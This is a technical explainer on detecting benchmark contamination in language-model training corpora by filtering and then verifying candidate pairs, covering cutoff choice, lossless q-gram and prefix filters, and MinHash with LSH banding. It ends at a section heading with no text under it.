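# Two-stage similarity search for benchmark items in training corpora, and how to set its candidate cutoff

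## Searching a training corpus for test questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Language models learn from training corpora, collections of text that can run to billions of passages, much of it from the web. Most benchmarks are also on the web, so their questions often end up in the text that models train on. Contamination is the presence in training data of a benchmark item (one test question, with its answer and any passage that belongs to it) or a copy of it. Someone who has the corpus can search for these copies, usually in two stages. The first stage uses a quick measure of similarity to pick out pairs of question and passage that might match, and the second uses a more intensive check to decide which of them do. The results depend heavily on the cutoff, which is the similarity at which the first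 stage passes a pair to the second.

### What a copied question does to a score

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by working through the questions and the other by using the answer key. Their scores don't show which student did which. With a language model, the evaluator usually can't check what was in the training data either.

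The distortion can be large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four public base models (models with only their first, general training) on 20 benchmarks. When the researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered, some wrote out other test questions and answers that the researchers had not shown them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the reference solutions. Its average over all the benchmarks fell from 85.17, the best of the four, to 68.55, the worst, when the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong. Neither average measures the model's ability, because the first gives credit for recall and the second denies credit for items that the model might have solved unaided.

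To measure how repeated copies of a test set affect scores, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores stayed near those of a clean model up to about ten copies, then jumped to the maximum at around a hundred. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gain vanished. The gain therefore looks like pure memorisation, although a more capable model might carry more over to altered problems. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters and solved almost none of the altered problems, with or without contamination.

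Larger models do seem to benefit from training on altered copies of test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworked versions of murder mysteries from half of the benchmark MuSR. On the other half, which had no copies in the training data, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. For one of the three, part of that gap arose because the model fine-tuned on clean data got worse during training. Still, the result suggests that altered copies are not harmless.

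### What the searcher is after

The search should produce a list of pairs, each containing a benchmark item and a passage that copies it. Finding one copy per item is not enough if a hundred copies have an effect that ten do not. The list can be used to clean the training data or correct the evaluation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) does both, removing matched items from the tests and matched text from the corpus. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, leaves the corpus unchanged and compares scores on test items with high and low overlap. The result depended on the matching rule. For the larger model, contamination gave a statistically significant boost on the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP when a match meant 13 consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), but no significant boost when it meant 20.

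Researchers disagree on how much a test item can be altered and still count as a copy. Angulo and colleagues count an item as leaked if it reached the corpus in any form, including translation and partial paraphrase. Spiesberger and colleagues also count any training example from which a model could learn to solve the test item, even if the example poses a more general problem. Most published matching rules are far stricter and look for long verbatim overlaps. Measuring how well a search works therefore requires a definition of a copy.

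The search also requires access to the training corpus, and most models are released without their training data. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, class searches of this type as white-box detection. Without access to the corpus, researchers must infer exposure from the model's behaviour, but Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that the common likelihood-based tests perform close to chance on fair comparisons and that only overlap search identifies the documents that leaked.

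### The price of comparing everything

The obvious algorithm compares each item with each passage. For 1,000 items and a billion passages, that makes a trillion pairs. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) describes such matching as inherently quadratic, meaning that doubling both collections quadruples the number of pairs. A benchmark usually stays the same size while corpora grow, so in practice the number of pairs grows in proportion to the corpus. A trillion pairs is realistic, since the audit in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* covered 303,139 items and up to a million documents from each of four corpora, or up to about 1.2 trillion pairs.

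Whether a trillion comparisons is too many depends on how much computation each one needs. The table is based on a 100-word item, a 100-word passage, and a processor core that performs a billion elementary steps per second.

| Comparison | Work for one pair | All $10^{12}$ pairs | One million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sets of words | up to 200 steps | about 56 core-hours | 0.2 seconds |
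| Aligning two texts word by word | 10,000 steps | about 2,800 core-hours | 10 seconds |
| Asking a language model | 500 tokens read, 10 written | 55 million dollars | 55 dollars |

A set comparison goes through two sorted word lists in parallel, taking at most one step per entry and often far fewer. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Set Similarity Join Techniques*, Mann, Augsten and Bouros (2016) stopped each comparison as soon as the outcome was certain. For pairs that had passed some quick tests, this often took two element comparisons or fewer, and 18 at most. An alignment fills in a grid with one cell for each pairing of a word in one text with a word in the other. Aligning characters instead, at six per word, takes 36 times as much work. The last row uses the price of Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a small, cheap model that costs 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million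 written. At that rate, one judgement costs about 0.0055 cents. A trillion judgements would require reading 500 trillion tokens, about 17 times the 30 trillion that Spiesberger and colleagues give for the training of some Llama 4 models.

The core-hours in the upper rows are too low because they ignore the time it takes to fetch the passages from memory or disk, but the ordering is still clear. Comparing word sets is practical on a very large scale, while a language model, the only one of the three methods that takes account of what the texts mean, can judge only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

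### Filter, then verify

Database researchers met the same problem earlier, in entity resolution, the task of finding records that describe the same person or product. Their standard answer has two steps, which Papadakis, Fisichella and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution*, call filtering and verification. The filter is a cheap test that selects pairs worth a closer look, for example all pairs that share most of their words. Each pair that it selects is a candidate pair, such as a question about Jupiter's moons and a web page that contains the same words. The verifier is the costlier test that decides whether a candidate pair is a match, for example a language model that reads both texts. In outline, following the pseudocode that Sandes, Teodoro and Melo (2017), in *Bitmap Filter*, give for comparing sets:

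```
build an index of the passages
for each benchmark item b:
    for each passage p that the index returns for b:
        if filter_score(b, p) >= candidate_cutoff:
            if verifier_score(b, p) >= decision_cutoff:
                report the pair (b, p)
```

The index lists the passages that contain each word, so a search only has to consider passages that share at least one word with the item, rather than the whole corpus.

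*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) shows how much this saves. The audit checked 1,673,514 items from sixteen collections of mathematics training problems against 1,949 benchmark questions, which makes 3.26 billion possible pairs. A combination of exact matching, word overlap and similarity of meaning left 21,796 candidate pairs, about one in 150,000. At the price in the table, a language model could judge all the candidates for little more than a dollar, while judging every pair would cost about 179,000 dollars.

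The scores themselves come from a handful of measures. The examples below all start from the item "which planet has the most moons".

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram (or shingle) | a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters | the item has five 2-grams of words, from "which planet" to "most moons" |
| Jaccard similarity | the number of elements two sets share, divided by the number found in either | "which planet has the fewest moons" shares 5 words of 7, so 0.71 |
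| Containment | the share of one text's elements that also occur in the other | "quiz night: which planet has the most moons, and which has none" contains all 6 words of the item, so 1, though the Jaccard similarity is only 0.6 |
| Edit distance | the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another | "which planet has the fewest moons" is one substitution away |
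| Embedding | a vector that a model computes to represent a text's meaning; the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity | "name the world with the largest number of satellites" shares only "the" with the item, but a good model gives the two questions similar vectors |

These measures can rank the same texts differently, so a score of 0.7 means little without the measure and unit used to compute it. The question about the fewest moons scores 0.71 on single words and is one edit away, yet it has a different answer. The scrambled copy "the most moons has which planet" has a Jaccard similarity of 1 on single words, because that measure depends only on which words appear, not on their order. In edit distance, the same copy is six words away, as far as a six-word sentence with no words in common. On 2-grams, the scrambled copy and the different question tie at 3 shared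 out of 7, or 0.43.

### Two cutoffs, two different jobs

The search outlined above uses two similarity cutoffs. The candidate cutoff is the lowest filter score at which a pair goes on to the verifier. It limits what the search can find and largely determines how much verification is needed. The decision cutoff is the lowest verifier score at which the searcher declares a pair a copy, so it determines which matches are reported or removed from the training data. A searcher who has kept the verifier's scores can change the decision cutoff in seconds, but lowering the candidate cutoff requires going back to the corpus.

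Two quantities describe how good a set of candidates is. Let $D$ be the set of all true copies, as pairs, and $C$ the set of candidate pairs. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap C|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

Recall is the share of the true copies that the candidates include, and precision is the share of the candidates that are true copies. Suppose a corpus holds ten copies of the question about moons, and the filter passes 200 pairs, eight of them copies. Recall is 0.8 and precision 0.04. A perfect verifier now throws out the 192 false candidates and lifts precision to 1. Recall stays at 0.8, because the verifier never sees the other two copies. In general,

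$$\text{recall of the search} = \text{recall of the filter} \times \text{share of the copies in } C \text{ that the verifier accepts}.$$

For this reason, Papadakis and colleagues prioritized recall over precision when they compared filters. For each filter, they looked for the settings with the highest precision among those that reached a recall of at least 0.9.

The copies lost at the cutoff are also hard to measure from the search's own results. Xin had reviewers label a sample of the candidate pairs by hand, then measured the share of copies among the candidates that each removal rule caught. Xin calls this figure candidate-frame recall because it excludes copies that never became candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues ranked training passages by the similarity of their embeddings to each item and had a language model judge the top of the list. The closest passage was a duplicate for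 28% of problems from the programming site CodeForces, while 76% of the problems had at least one duplicate among the closest 100 passages. A searcher who checked only the closest passage would have reported most of these problems as clean, even with a better judge.

Errors in the decision cutoff differ in that someone can still look up the affected pairs and correct them. From the same pool of candidates, Xin's strictest rule, which requires a nearly exact match, removes 82 training items, while the loosest, which also accepts a cosine of 0.80 between embeddings, removes 16,067. The looser rule may remove legitimate exercises, and the stricter one may leave test questions in the training data.

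All this favors a low candidate cutoff, because a false candidate adds only one verification, while a missed match can't be recovered later. How low to set it depends on how much computation each verification takes. When verification takes very little, elaborate filtering uses more time than it saves. Mann and colleagues found that, of the seven algorithms they tested, the two with the most sophisticated filters and the smallest candidate sets were the slowest. A language model needs far more computation to verify each candidate, so a stricter filter can save more time than it adds.

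False candidates do more than add verification work, however, because real verifiers mistakenly accept some of them. In a check against human labels, the language model that Spiesberger and colleagues used accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. That error rate is acceptable for a few hundred candidates, but with a million candidates, of which a hundred are true copies, it could produce 55,000 false reports and make the true copies very hard to find. Spiesberger and colleagues sent the pairs that their first judge had flagged to a stronger model, which reduces the problem at some extra cost. Without a verifier of that quality, lowering the candidate cutoff raises nominal recall but produces a list with too many false reports to be usable.

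## Order-insensitive filters that lose no match

If the verifier is a fixed rule, such as "accept any passage within two word edits of the item", the searcher can calculate the candidate cutoff instead of guessing it. The cutoff is the lowest filter score that an accepted pair can have. A filter with this cutoff is lossless, which Burkhardt and Kärkkäinen (2002), in *One-Gapped q-Gram Filters for Levenshtein Distance*, define as never discarding an actual match. Some lossless filters ignore word order completely, even when the verifier uses edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), which depends heavily on order.

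### Why ignoring order can be safe

Suppose the verifier computes a distance $d_v(x,y)$ between item $x$ and passage $y$ and accepts the pair when that distance is at most $k$. The filter computes a cheaper distance $d_f$, and for every possible pair

$$d_f(x,y) \le d_v(x,y).$$

If $d_f$ is greater than $k$, then $d_v$ is too, so the searcher can discard the pair without running the verifier, which would have rejected it. If $d_f$ is at most $k$, the verifier might accept or reject the pair, so it becomes a candidate. When the scores are similarities instead of distances, the inequality reverses, and the filter's score must be at least as high as the verifier's.

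The filter can be very inaccurate and still satisfy this condition. A filter that compares only which words occur puts the scrambled question about moons at distance 0 from the original, although six edits separate them. This underestimate leads to one unnecessary verification, whereas an overestimate could lose a match. Ignoring order is safe here because reordering words adds to the edit distance but not to the filter's estimate, so the filter can only underestimate the distance.

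### Bag distance

A bag, or multiset, is a set that keeps count of repeats. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the bags of words in $x$ and $y$. Cross out one word in $X$ for each matching word in $Y$, and call what remains $X - Y$. The bag distance is the larger of the two remainders:

$$d_{\text{bag}}(x,y) = \max(|X - Y|,\ |Y - X|).$$

Mergen (2024), in *Usage of the Bag Distance Filtering with In-Memory Metric Trees*, illustrates this with the letters of "bang" and "banana". The longer word has three letters left over (a, a and n) and the shorter has one (g), so the bag distance is 3. The edit distance is also 3, because turning "bang" into "banana" takes one substitution (g to a) and two insertions (n and a).

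Bag distance never exceeds edit distance. Take a shortest series of edits that turns $x$ into $y$, with $i$ insertions, $d$ deletions and $s$ substitutions. The edits must remove every word in $X - Y$, and only deletions and substitutions remove words, one each, so $|X - Y| \le d + s$. They must also add every word in $Y - X$, and only insertions and substitutions add words, one each, so $|Y - X| \le i + s$. Both remainders are therefore at most $i + d + s$, which is the edit distance.

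Changing "ten" to "twenty" in the item "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers" takes one substitution, so the edit distance between the two questions is 1. Each bag contains one word that the other lacks, so the bag distance is also 1. A verifier that allows one edit would accept this pair, and the filter passes it.

Since the two remainders consist of everything the texts don't share, the definition also gives

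$$d_{\text{bag}}(x,y) = \max(|x|,|y|) - |X \cap Y|,$$

where $|x|$ is the number of words in $x$ and the overlap counts repeats. Requiring a bag distance of at most $k$ therefore means requiring at least $\max(|x|,|y|) - k$ shared words. The repeats matter. The question about odd numbers contains "the" twice, and it shares nine words with the altered version if both occurrences count. A program that stores each word once finds only eight. For one edit in a ten-word text the required number is nine, so that program would discard a pair that the verifier accepts.

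Most copies of benchmark items are inside longer pages, where the surrounding text would make the bag distance large. The searcher can instead use one side of the definition, counting only the item's words that are missing from the passage. If some stretch of the passage is within $k$ edits of the item, at most $k$ of the item's words can be missing. This filter is still lossless, but it rules out fewer passages as they get longer, since a long page contains most common words anyway.

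The filter saves time because comparing two bags of words takes far fewer steps than aligning two texts. Let $F(k)$ be the share of pairs with a bag distance of at most $k$, and let $c_{\text{bag}}$ and $c_{\text{edit}}$ be the costs of the two computations. The filter runs on every pair and the alignment only on the share $F(k)$, so the fraction of work saved, as Mergen gives it, is

$$S = 1 - F(k) - \frac{c_{\text{bag}}}{c_{\text{edit}}}.$$

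For two 100-word texts, the filter takes 200 steps and the full comparison takes 10,000, so the last term is 0.02. The filter then saves 97% of the work if 1% of pairs pass, but adds work if 99% pass. Bartolini, Ciaccia and Patella (2002), in *String matching with metric trees using an approximate distance*, applied bag distance inside a tree-shaped index of strings and improved performance by up to 90%. In *Searching in Metric Spaces with User-Defined and Approximate Distances*, Ciaccia and Patella (2002) proved that the saving in computation can be estimated from the data set alone, regardless of the index used. A searcher can therefore estimate $F(k)$ on a sample of pairs before deciding whether to use the filter.

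### The q-gram lemma

A filter can capture some information about word order by counting shared runs of words instead of shared single words, which carry none. These runs are n-grams, which the string-matching literature calls q-grams, where $q$ is the length of the run. Most experiments in that literature use characters, but the mathematics is the same for words.

The q-gram lemma states that if $x$ and $y$ are within $k$ edits of each other, they share at least

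$$\max(|x|,|y|) - q + 1 - kq$$

q-grams, counting repeats. For the proof, let $x$ be the longer text. It contains $|x| - q + 1$ q-grams, one for each starting position. Deleting or replacing a word destroys only the q-grams that contain it, at most $q$ of them. Inserting a word destroys only those that span the gap, at most $q - 1$. After $k$ edits, no more than $kq$ of the original q-grams have gone, and the rest still occur in $y$. Jokinen and Ukkonen, in *Two algorithms for approximate string matching in static texts*, proved the lemma in 1991 for a pattern somewhere inside a longer text.

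The question about odd numbers has ten words and therefore eight trigrams (runs of three words). Changing "ten" to "twenty" removes "the first ten", "first ten odd" and "ten odd numbers". The other five remain, which is exactly the lemma's minimum of $10 - 3 + 1 - 3 = 5$, so a filter that required six shared trigrams would miss the pair. Burkhardt and Kärkkäinen note that, in general, if the cutoff depends only on the length of the pattern and the number of edits, raising it above this minimum may make the filter lose matches.

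With $q = 1$, the lemma requires $\max(|x|,|y|) - k$ shared words, which is the same as the bag distance filter. Filters that use longer runs reject different false candidates. For example, "What is the sum of the first hundred primes" shares the same five trigrams with the original question, so it passes the trigram filter for one edit, but the bag filter rejects it because its bag distance is 3. Since neither filter discards a true match, a searcher can apply both without losing any.

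Ukkonen (1991), in *Approximate String Matching with q-grams and Maximal Matches*, expresses the idea as a distance that a program can compute in linear time and that gives a lower bound on the edit distance. This distance is the total number of q-grams that either text has in excess of the other. One edit removes at most $q$ q-grams and creates at most $q$, so the total divided by $2q$ can't exceed the edit distance. Here the two questions have three unmatched trigrams each, so their edit distance is at least $6 / 6 = 1$.

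### One verifier, many cutoffs

The lemma gives a different cutoff for each text length, even though the verifier's rule stays the same. The table assumes that the verifier allows one edit, the two texts have equal length, and no trigram repeats within a text.

| Words in each text | Trigrams in each text | Trigrams they must share | Lowest Jaccard similarity of the trigram sets |
|---|---|---|---|
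| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 28 | 25 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 98 | 95 | 0.94 |

A single Jaccard cutoff of 0.8 would lose ten-word matches and send the verifier many 100-word pairs that can't pass. Part of the difference comes from the verifier's rule, because one edit changes a short question much more than a long one. If the verifier instead allows one edit for every ten words, the lowest similarities a match can have are 0.45, 0.51 and 0.53 for texts of 10, 30 and 100 words. These are much closer together, but the shortest items still need the lowest cutoff.

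The lemma is no help once its bound reaches zero. It guarantees a shared q-gram after $k$ edits only if the text has at least $q(k+1)$ words. The same limit applies to the familiar rule that a match must share a run of 13 tokens, one of the two run lengths in *HRM-Text*. In a 100-token item, at least one 13-token run always survives six edits, but seven edits, one at every thirteenth token, can destroy them all. In a 25-token item, a single edit can destroy every such run.

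*Approximate String Joins in a Database (Almost) for Free* (Gravano, Ipeirotis and colleagues, 2001), which brought q-gram filters into ordinary databases, overlooked this limit. Its query found pairs of strings by looking up the q-grams they shared. When the bound is zero or negative, two strings can match without sharing any q-gram, so the query missed some matches although the paper presented it as free of false dismissals. In a later erratum, Gravano and colleagues reported that the query had missed 341,066 of 593,220 matching pairs in one set of customer records, using character trigrams and allowing up to three edits. Most of the missed pairs were trivial, like "SUN" and "IBM", which match because three edits can replace every letter. Without the trivial pairs, the query had still missed 18% of the matches. The corrected query compares all the short strings directly, using only their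 lengths as a filter.

An index of benchmark items needs the same exception for very short questions. The formula must also match how the program splits text into q-grams. Gravano and colleagues add $q - 1$ dummy symbols at each end of a string, which creates extra q-grams and raises the bound to $\max(|x|,|y|) + q - 1 - kq$. For the ten-word question, this bound requires nine shared trigrams. The question has only eight trigrams without the dummy symbols, so applying this bound to unpadded text would discard even exact copies.

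When an item is inside a longer passage, the formula uses the item's length, not the passage's. The q-grams should be counted within one part of the passage, because a long page about arithmetic might contain "what is the" in one paragraph and "the sum of" in another. Jokinen and Ukkonen divide the text into overlapping stretches, each a little under twice the length of the item, so that no occurrence is missed at a boundary. For a ten-word item, each stretch has 18 words and shares nine with the next. The program looks up the item's q-grams in an index of positions and, for each occurrence, adds one to the count of every stretch in which it begins. When a count reaches the bound, the program aligns that part of the text with the item.

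### Filters for a Jaccard cutoff

Jaccard similarity can also be the verifier. In that case the rule is to accept a pair when the similarity of its two word sets is at least $t$, and the filters avoid computing most of the similarities. Here $x$ and $y$ are sets, so each word counts once. If they share $o$ words, the union has $|x| + |y| - o$ words, and the rule becomes

$$\frac{o}{|x| + |y| - o} \ge t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad o \ge \frac{t}{1+t}\,(|x| + |y|).$$

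For two sets of ten tokens and $t = 0.8$, the right-hand side is 8.89. Bellas and Gounaris (2018), in *Speeding-up the Verification Phase of Set Similarity Joins in the GPGPU paradigm*, use this example and round up to nine shared tokens. Eight would give a similarity of only $8/12 = 0.67$, and nine would give $9/11 = 0.82$.

The **length filter** uses only the sizes of the sets. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller set, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. A similarity of at least $t$ is therefore possible only if

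$$t\,|x| \le |y| \le |x|/t.$$

A ten-word set at $t = 0.8$ can only match sets of 8 to 12 words. This range is easy to miscalculate, and an error can lose matches. For a set of six tokens, Bellas and Gounaris give a range of 4 to 6, but their formula gives 4.8 to 7.5, which allows sets of 5 to 7 tokens. A program using the 4-to-6 range would miss a seven-token set that contains all six tokens and has a similarity of 0.86.

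The **prefix filter** avoids looking up every word. It sorts the words of every set in the same fixed order, usually from the rarest in the corpus to the most common. If two sets $x$ and $y$ share at least $o$ words, then the first $|x| - o + 1$ words of $x$ and the first $|y| - o + 1$ words of $y$ share at least one word. This is because at least $o - 1$ other shared words follow the first shared word in each list, so that word must be among those first words in both.

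When the program builds the index, it doesn't yet know which sets it will compare. It can use the fact that the union contains all of $x$, so any match must share at least $t|x|$ words with it. This gives a prefix length that depends on one set only:

$$\lfloor (1-t)\,|x| \rfloor + 1.$$

For ten words and $t = 0.8$, the prefix has three words, and the index can leave out the other seven. Rounding can still cause missed matches. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(1 - 0.8) \times 10$ is slightly below 2, so a program that rounds it down without correcting for this gets 1 and keeps only two words. It then misses a set made up of the eight most common of the ten words, although that set's similarity is exactly 0.8.

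The pair of questions about odd numbers also lies exactly on this boundary. Each has nine distinct words, they share eight, and the union has ten, so the similarity is 0.8 and the required overlap is $0.8/1.8 \times 18 = 8$. Each prefix has two words. If "odd" is the rarest word, followed by "twenty", "sum" and "ten", the prefixes are "odd, sum" and "odd, twenty". Both contain "odd", so the pair becomes a candidate.

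The **positional filter** looks at where the prefixes meet. If the first shared word is at position $i$ in the sorted list for $x$ and position $j$ in the list for $y$, the sets can share at most

$$1 + \min(|x| - i,\ |y| - j)$$

words. These positions belong to the sorted lists, so the filter still ignores the order of words in the text. Sandes and colleagues give an example with sets of seven and six tokens and $t = 0.6$. The first shared token is third in the smaller set, where only three more follow. The overlap is at most four and the union at least nine, so the similarity can't exceed $4/9 = 0.44$, and the program discards the pair.

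The same reasoning works for containment, which is better suited to finding items inside long pages. If an item has 100 different words and the verifier requires 80% of them to occur in the passage, at most 20 can be missing, so any 21 must include at least one that occurs. The program can therefore look up only the 21 rarest. It must still index every word of each passage, because a long passage can contain the item's words among many rarer ones.

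### Which filters save time

Lossless filters all return the same final matches, so they are compared on speed. In tests on customer records, Gravano and colleagues found that the length filter alone left 40 to 70% of all pairs of personal names as candidates, since most names are similar in length. It left 1.5 to 10% on two other sets with more varied lengths. Adding the q-gram count filter removed more than 99% of the remaining candidates on average. A further filter, which ignores shared q-grams that lie more than $k$ places apart in the two strings, halved the number still left.

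How the program applied the filters mattered as much as which ones it used. On a sample of 1,000 names, comparing every pair by edit distance took about half an hour. When the program first tested every pair with the filters, it took slightly longer. The same filters cut the time to between 48 and 91 seconds when the database could use them to avoid generating most of the pairs. In these tests, runs of two characters seemed best, and runs of more than three were consistently worse. This result comes from short strings of letters, so it is little help in choosing how many words a run should contain.

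Mann and colleagues found that, for sets of words, elaborate filters often take more time than they save. They compared seven algorithms, including AllPairs, which uses only the prefix and length filters. Christiani, Pagh and Sivertsen (2017), in *Scalable and Robust Set Similarity Join*, report that an optimised version of AllPairs was most often the fastest of the seven, and that it never took more than 2.16 times as long as the fastest algorithm. According to Sandes and colleagues, PPJoin+ was the slowest. It adds the positional filter and another that searches the rest of each list. When Bellas and Gounaris moved verification to a graphics processor, the whole search became at most 2.6 times faster, because indexing and filtering on the main processor still took a large part of the time.

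A new filter can still help if it takes little enough computation. Sandes and colleagues use hash functions to map each set's tokens to positions in a short bit string. In the simplest version, a bit is 1 if any token maps to it. Each position where two strings differ corresponds to at least one token that the sets don't share. With $h$ differing positions, the overlap is at most $(|x| + |y| - h)/2$, and a processor can count the differences in a few instructions. Adding bit strings to four existing algorithms sped up 90% of the experiments, by 1.43 times on average.

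The balance shifts again when verification is slow. *APPROXJOIN* (Mandulak, Ferdous and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that tolerates misspelt words. It has to find the best pairing between the words of two sets, and the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of their size. Earlier researchers responded with stricter filters. *APPROXJOIN* instead pairs the words approximately, which made the search 2 to 19 times faster while keeping about 99% of the matches. The other 1% or so are lost in the second stage, so a search can miss matches even when its filter loses none.

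Prefix filters work best when texts are short, the required similarity is high and rare words are plentiful. For a set of 100 words, the prefix has 11 words at $t = 0.9$ but 51 at $t = 0.5$, and many of those 51 will occur in a huge number of passages. With sets of 100 tokens or more and a cutoff of 0.5, Christiani and colleagues achieved speedups of more than ten times by accepting a recall of 90%. Their method uses random hashing, like the better-known MinHash, and doesn't guarantee finding every match.

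### What the guarantee covers

A lossless filter keeps every item that its verifier would accept, but this doesn't guarantee that the verifier accepts the right items. Christiani and colleagues describe even an exact search for similar sets as "only an approximation of the desired result set".

In the question about odd numbers, replacing "ten" with "twenty" changes the answer from 100 to 400, but a verifier that allows one edit accepts the pair. The rewording "Add the ten smallest odd positive integers" keeps the answer but shares only three words with the original. Its bag distance is 7, so any verifier that allows fewer than seven edits rejects it, and the filter loses no match by discarding it first. Yet many people would call the rewording a copy and might hesitate over the "twenty" version.

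The guarantee also fails if the searcher changes the verifier but keeps the filter. Suppose a page with 500 distinct words includes an exact copy of an item with 100 distinct words. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.2, so the length filter for $t = 0.8$ discards the page. That is correct if the verifier requires a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, but if it measures containment, the filter loses a perfect match. Each new verification rule needs its own calculation, and Gravano and colleagues do one for a form of edit distance that adds a fixed amount for moving a block of text.

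Such a calculation isn't possible when the verifier is a language model or a human reader, because neither applies a formula that sets a minimum number of shared words. Either might accept a rewording that shares no words with the item. Only a cutoff of zero shared words is certain to keep such a rewording, and that cutoff sends the whole corpus to the verifier.

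## Hashing, sampling and embedding filters

Lossless filters slow down when texts are long and the required similarity is low, and nobody can derive a useful one for a verifier that compares meaning. In these cases, searchers usually accept a filter that loses some matches. Some filters lose matches at random, and a second run with a different random seed recovers most of them. Others lose a whole class of copies because the similarity measure scores those copies low, so repeating the search doesn't help.

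### MinHash

MinHash replaces a set of words or n-grams with a short list of numbers, so comparing two long texts takes no more work than comparing two short ones. It uses a hash function, which gives each word a number that looks random but is always the same for that word. The program hashes every word in a text and keeps only the smallest number.

Take the questions "which planet has the most moons" and "which planet has the fewest moons". Together they contain seven different words, and each of the seven is equally likely to have the smallest number. If one of the five shared words has it, both questions have the same minimum. If "most" or "fewest" has it, only one of the questions contains that word, and the minima differ. The minima therefore agree with probability 5/7, which is the Jaccard similarity of the two questions. The same argument works for any sets $A$ and $B$ with Jaccard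 similarity $s$:

$$P(\min h(A) = \min h(B)) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = s.$$

Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues (2016), in *LSH Ensemble*, credit this result to the computer scientist Andrei Broder.

A single pair of minima gives little information, so the program repeats the procedure with $n$ different hash functions. The list of $n$ minima is the text's signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates $s$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For a true similarity of 0.5, that is 0.04 with 128 hash functions and 0.16 with ten. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), which looks for duplicate articles, uses ten and describes that number as the usual choice. It sets the required number of agreements by trial on a validation sample, which is sensible with such a noisy estimate.

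The number of hash functions needed also depends on the similarity being estimated. Satuluri and Parthasarathy (2011), in *Bayesian Locality Sensitive Hashing for Fast Similarity Search*, calculated that getting within 0.05 of the true value 95% of the time takes 350 hashes when the similarity is 0.5 but only 16 when it is 0.95.

### Banding as a soft cutoff

Signatures make each comparison faster, but a trillion pairs would still have to be compared. Banding avoids most of these comparisons. The program cuts each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, called rows. For each band, it puts all texts with the same $r$ numbers into one bucket. Two texts become a candidate pair if they share a bucket in at least one band. This is a form of locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), in which similar texts are more likely than dissimilar ones to share a bucket.

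All $r$ numbers in a band agree with probability $s^r$, so the band fails to match with probability $1 - s^r$. The pair is lost only if all $b$ bands fail, which gives

$$P(\text{candidate}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

With 16 bands of 4 rows and a similarity of 0.8, each band matches with probability $0.8^4 = 0.41$. All 16 fail to match with probability $0.59^{16}$, or about 0.0002, so the pair almost always becomes a candidate. At a similarity of 0.5, each band matches only 6% of the time, and the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.64. The table shows the results of dividing the same 64 hashes differently.

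| Bands and rows | $(1/b)^{1/r}$ | Candidate probability at $s=0.3$ | At $s=0.5$ | At $s=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bands of 2 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| 16 bands of 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.9998 |
| 8 bands of 8 | 0.77 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 4 bands of 16 | 0.92 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.11 |

Choosing $b$ and $r$ therefore sets a candidate cutoff, but a soft one, because the probability rises gradually with similarity instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues approximate the cutoff as $(1/b)^{1/r}$. Relying on this value is risky. For 16 bands of 4 it is 0.5, and the search misses more than a third of the pairs with exactly that similarity.

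A searcher who wants to lose at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs at similarity $t$ can solve the formula for the number of bands instead, as Satuluri and Parthasarathy do:

$$b = \left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log(1 - t^r)} \right\rceil.$$

With four rows per band and a permitted loss of 3%, the search needs 7 bands at a similarity of 0.8 and 55 at 0.5. Zhu and colleagues choose $b$ and $r$ by minimising the sum of the errors from false candidates and lost matches. Weighting the two equally doesn't suit a contamination search, because a lost match usually does more harm than an extra verification.

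The low end of the curve also matters because there are so many unrelated pairs. With 16 bands of 4, a pair with a similarity of 0.1 has a 0.16% chance of becoming a candidate. If 1% of a trillion pairs were that similar, they would add 16 million candidates.

Losses from banding are random, so more hashing reduces them. Christiani and colleagues point out that if each run of a randomised search finds a given match with probability 0.9, three independent runs find it with probability 0.999. Adding bands has the same effect as adding runs.

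An index of the bands for a whole corpus needs a lot of storage. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) estimates 277 terabytes for five billion documents. It replaces the index with Bloom filters, compact arrays of bits that show whether a band has occurred before, and this used one-eighteenth of the disk space on 39 million academic documents. Bloom filters can remove duplicates as they arrive, but they can't produce a list of matching pairs because they don't record which document a band came from. For a benchmark search, it is usually easier to index the few thousand test questions and check the corpus against them.

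### Stopping a comparison early

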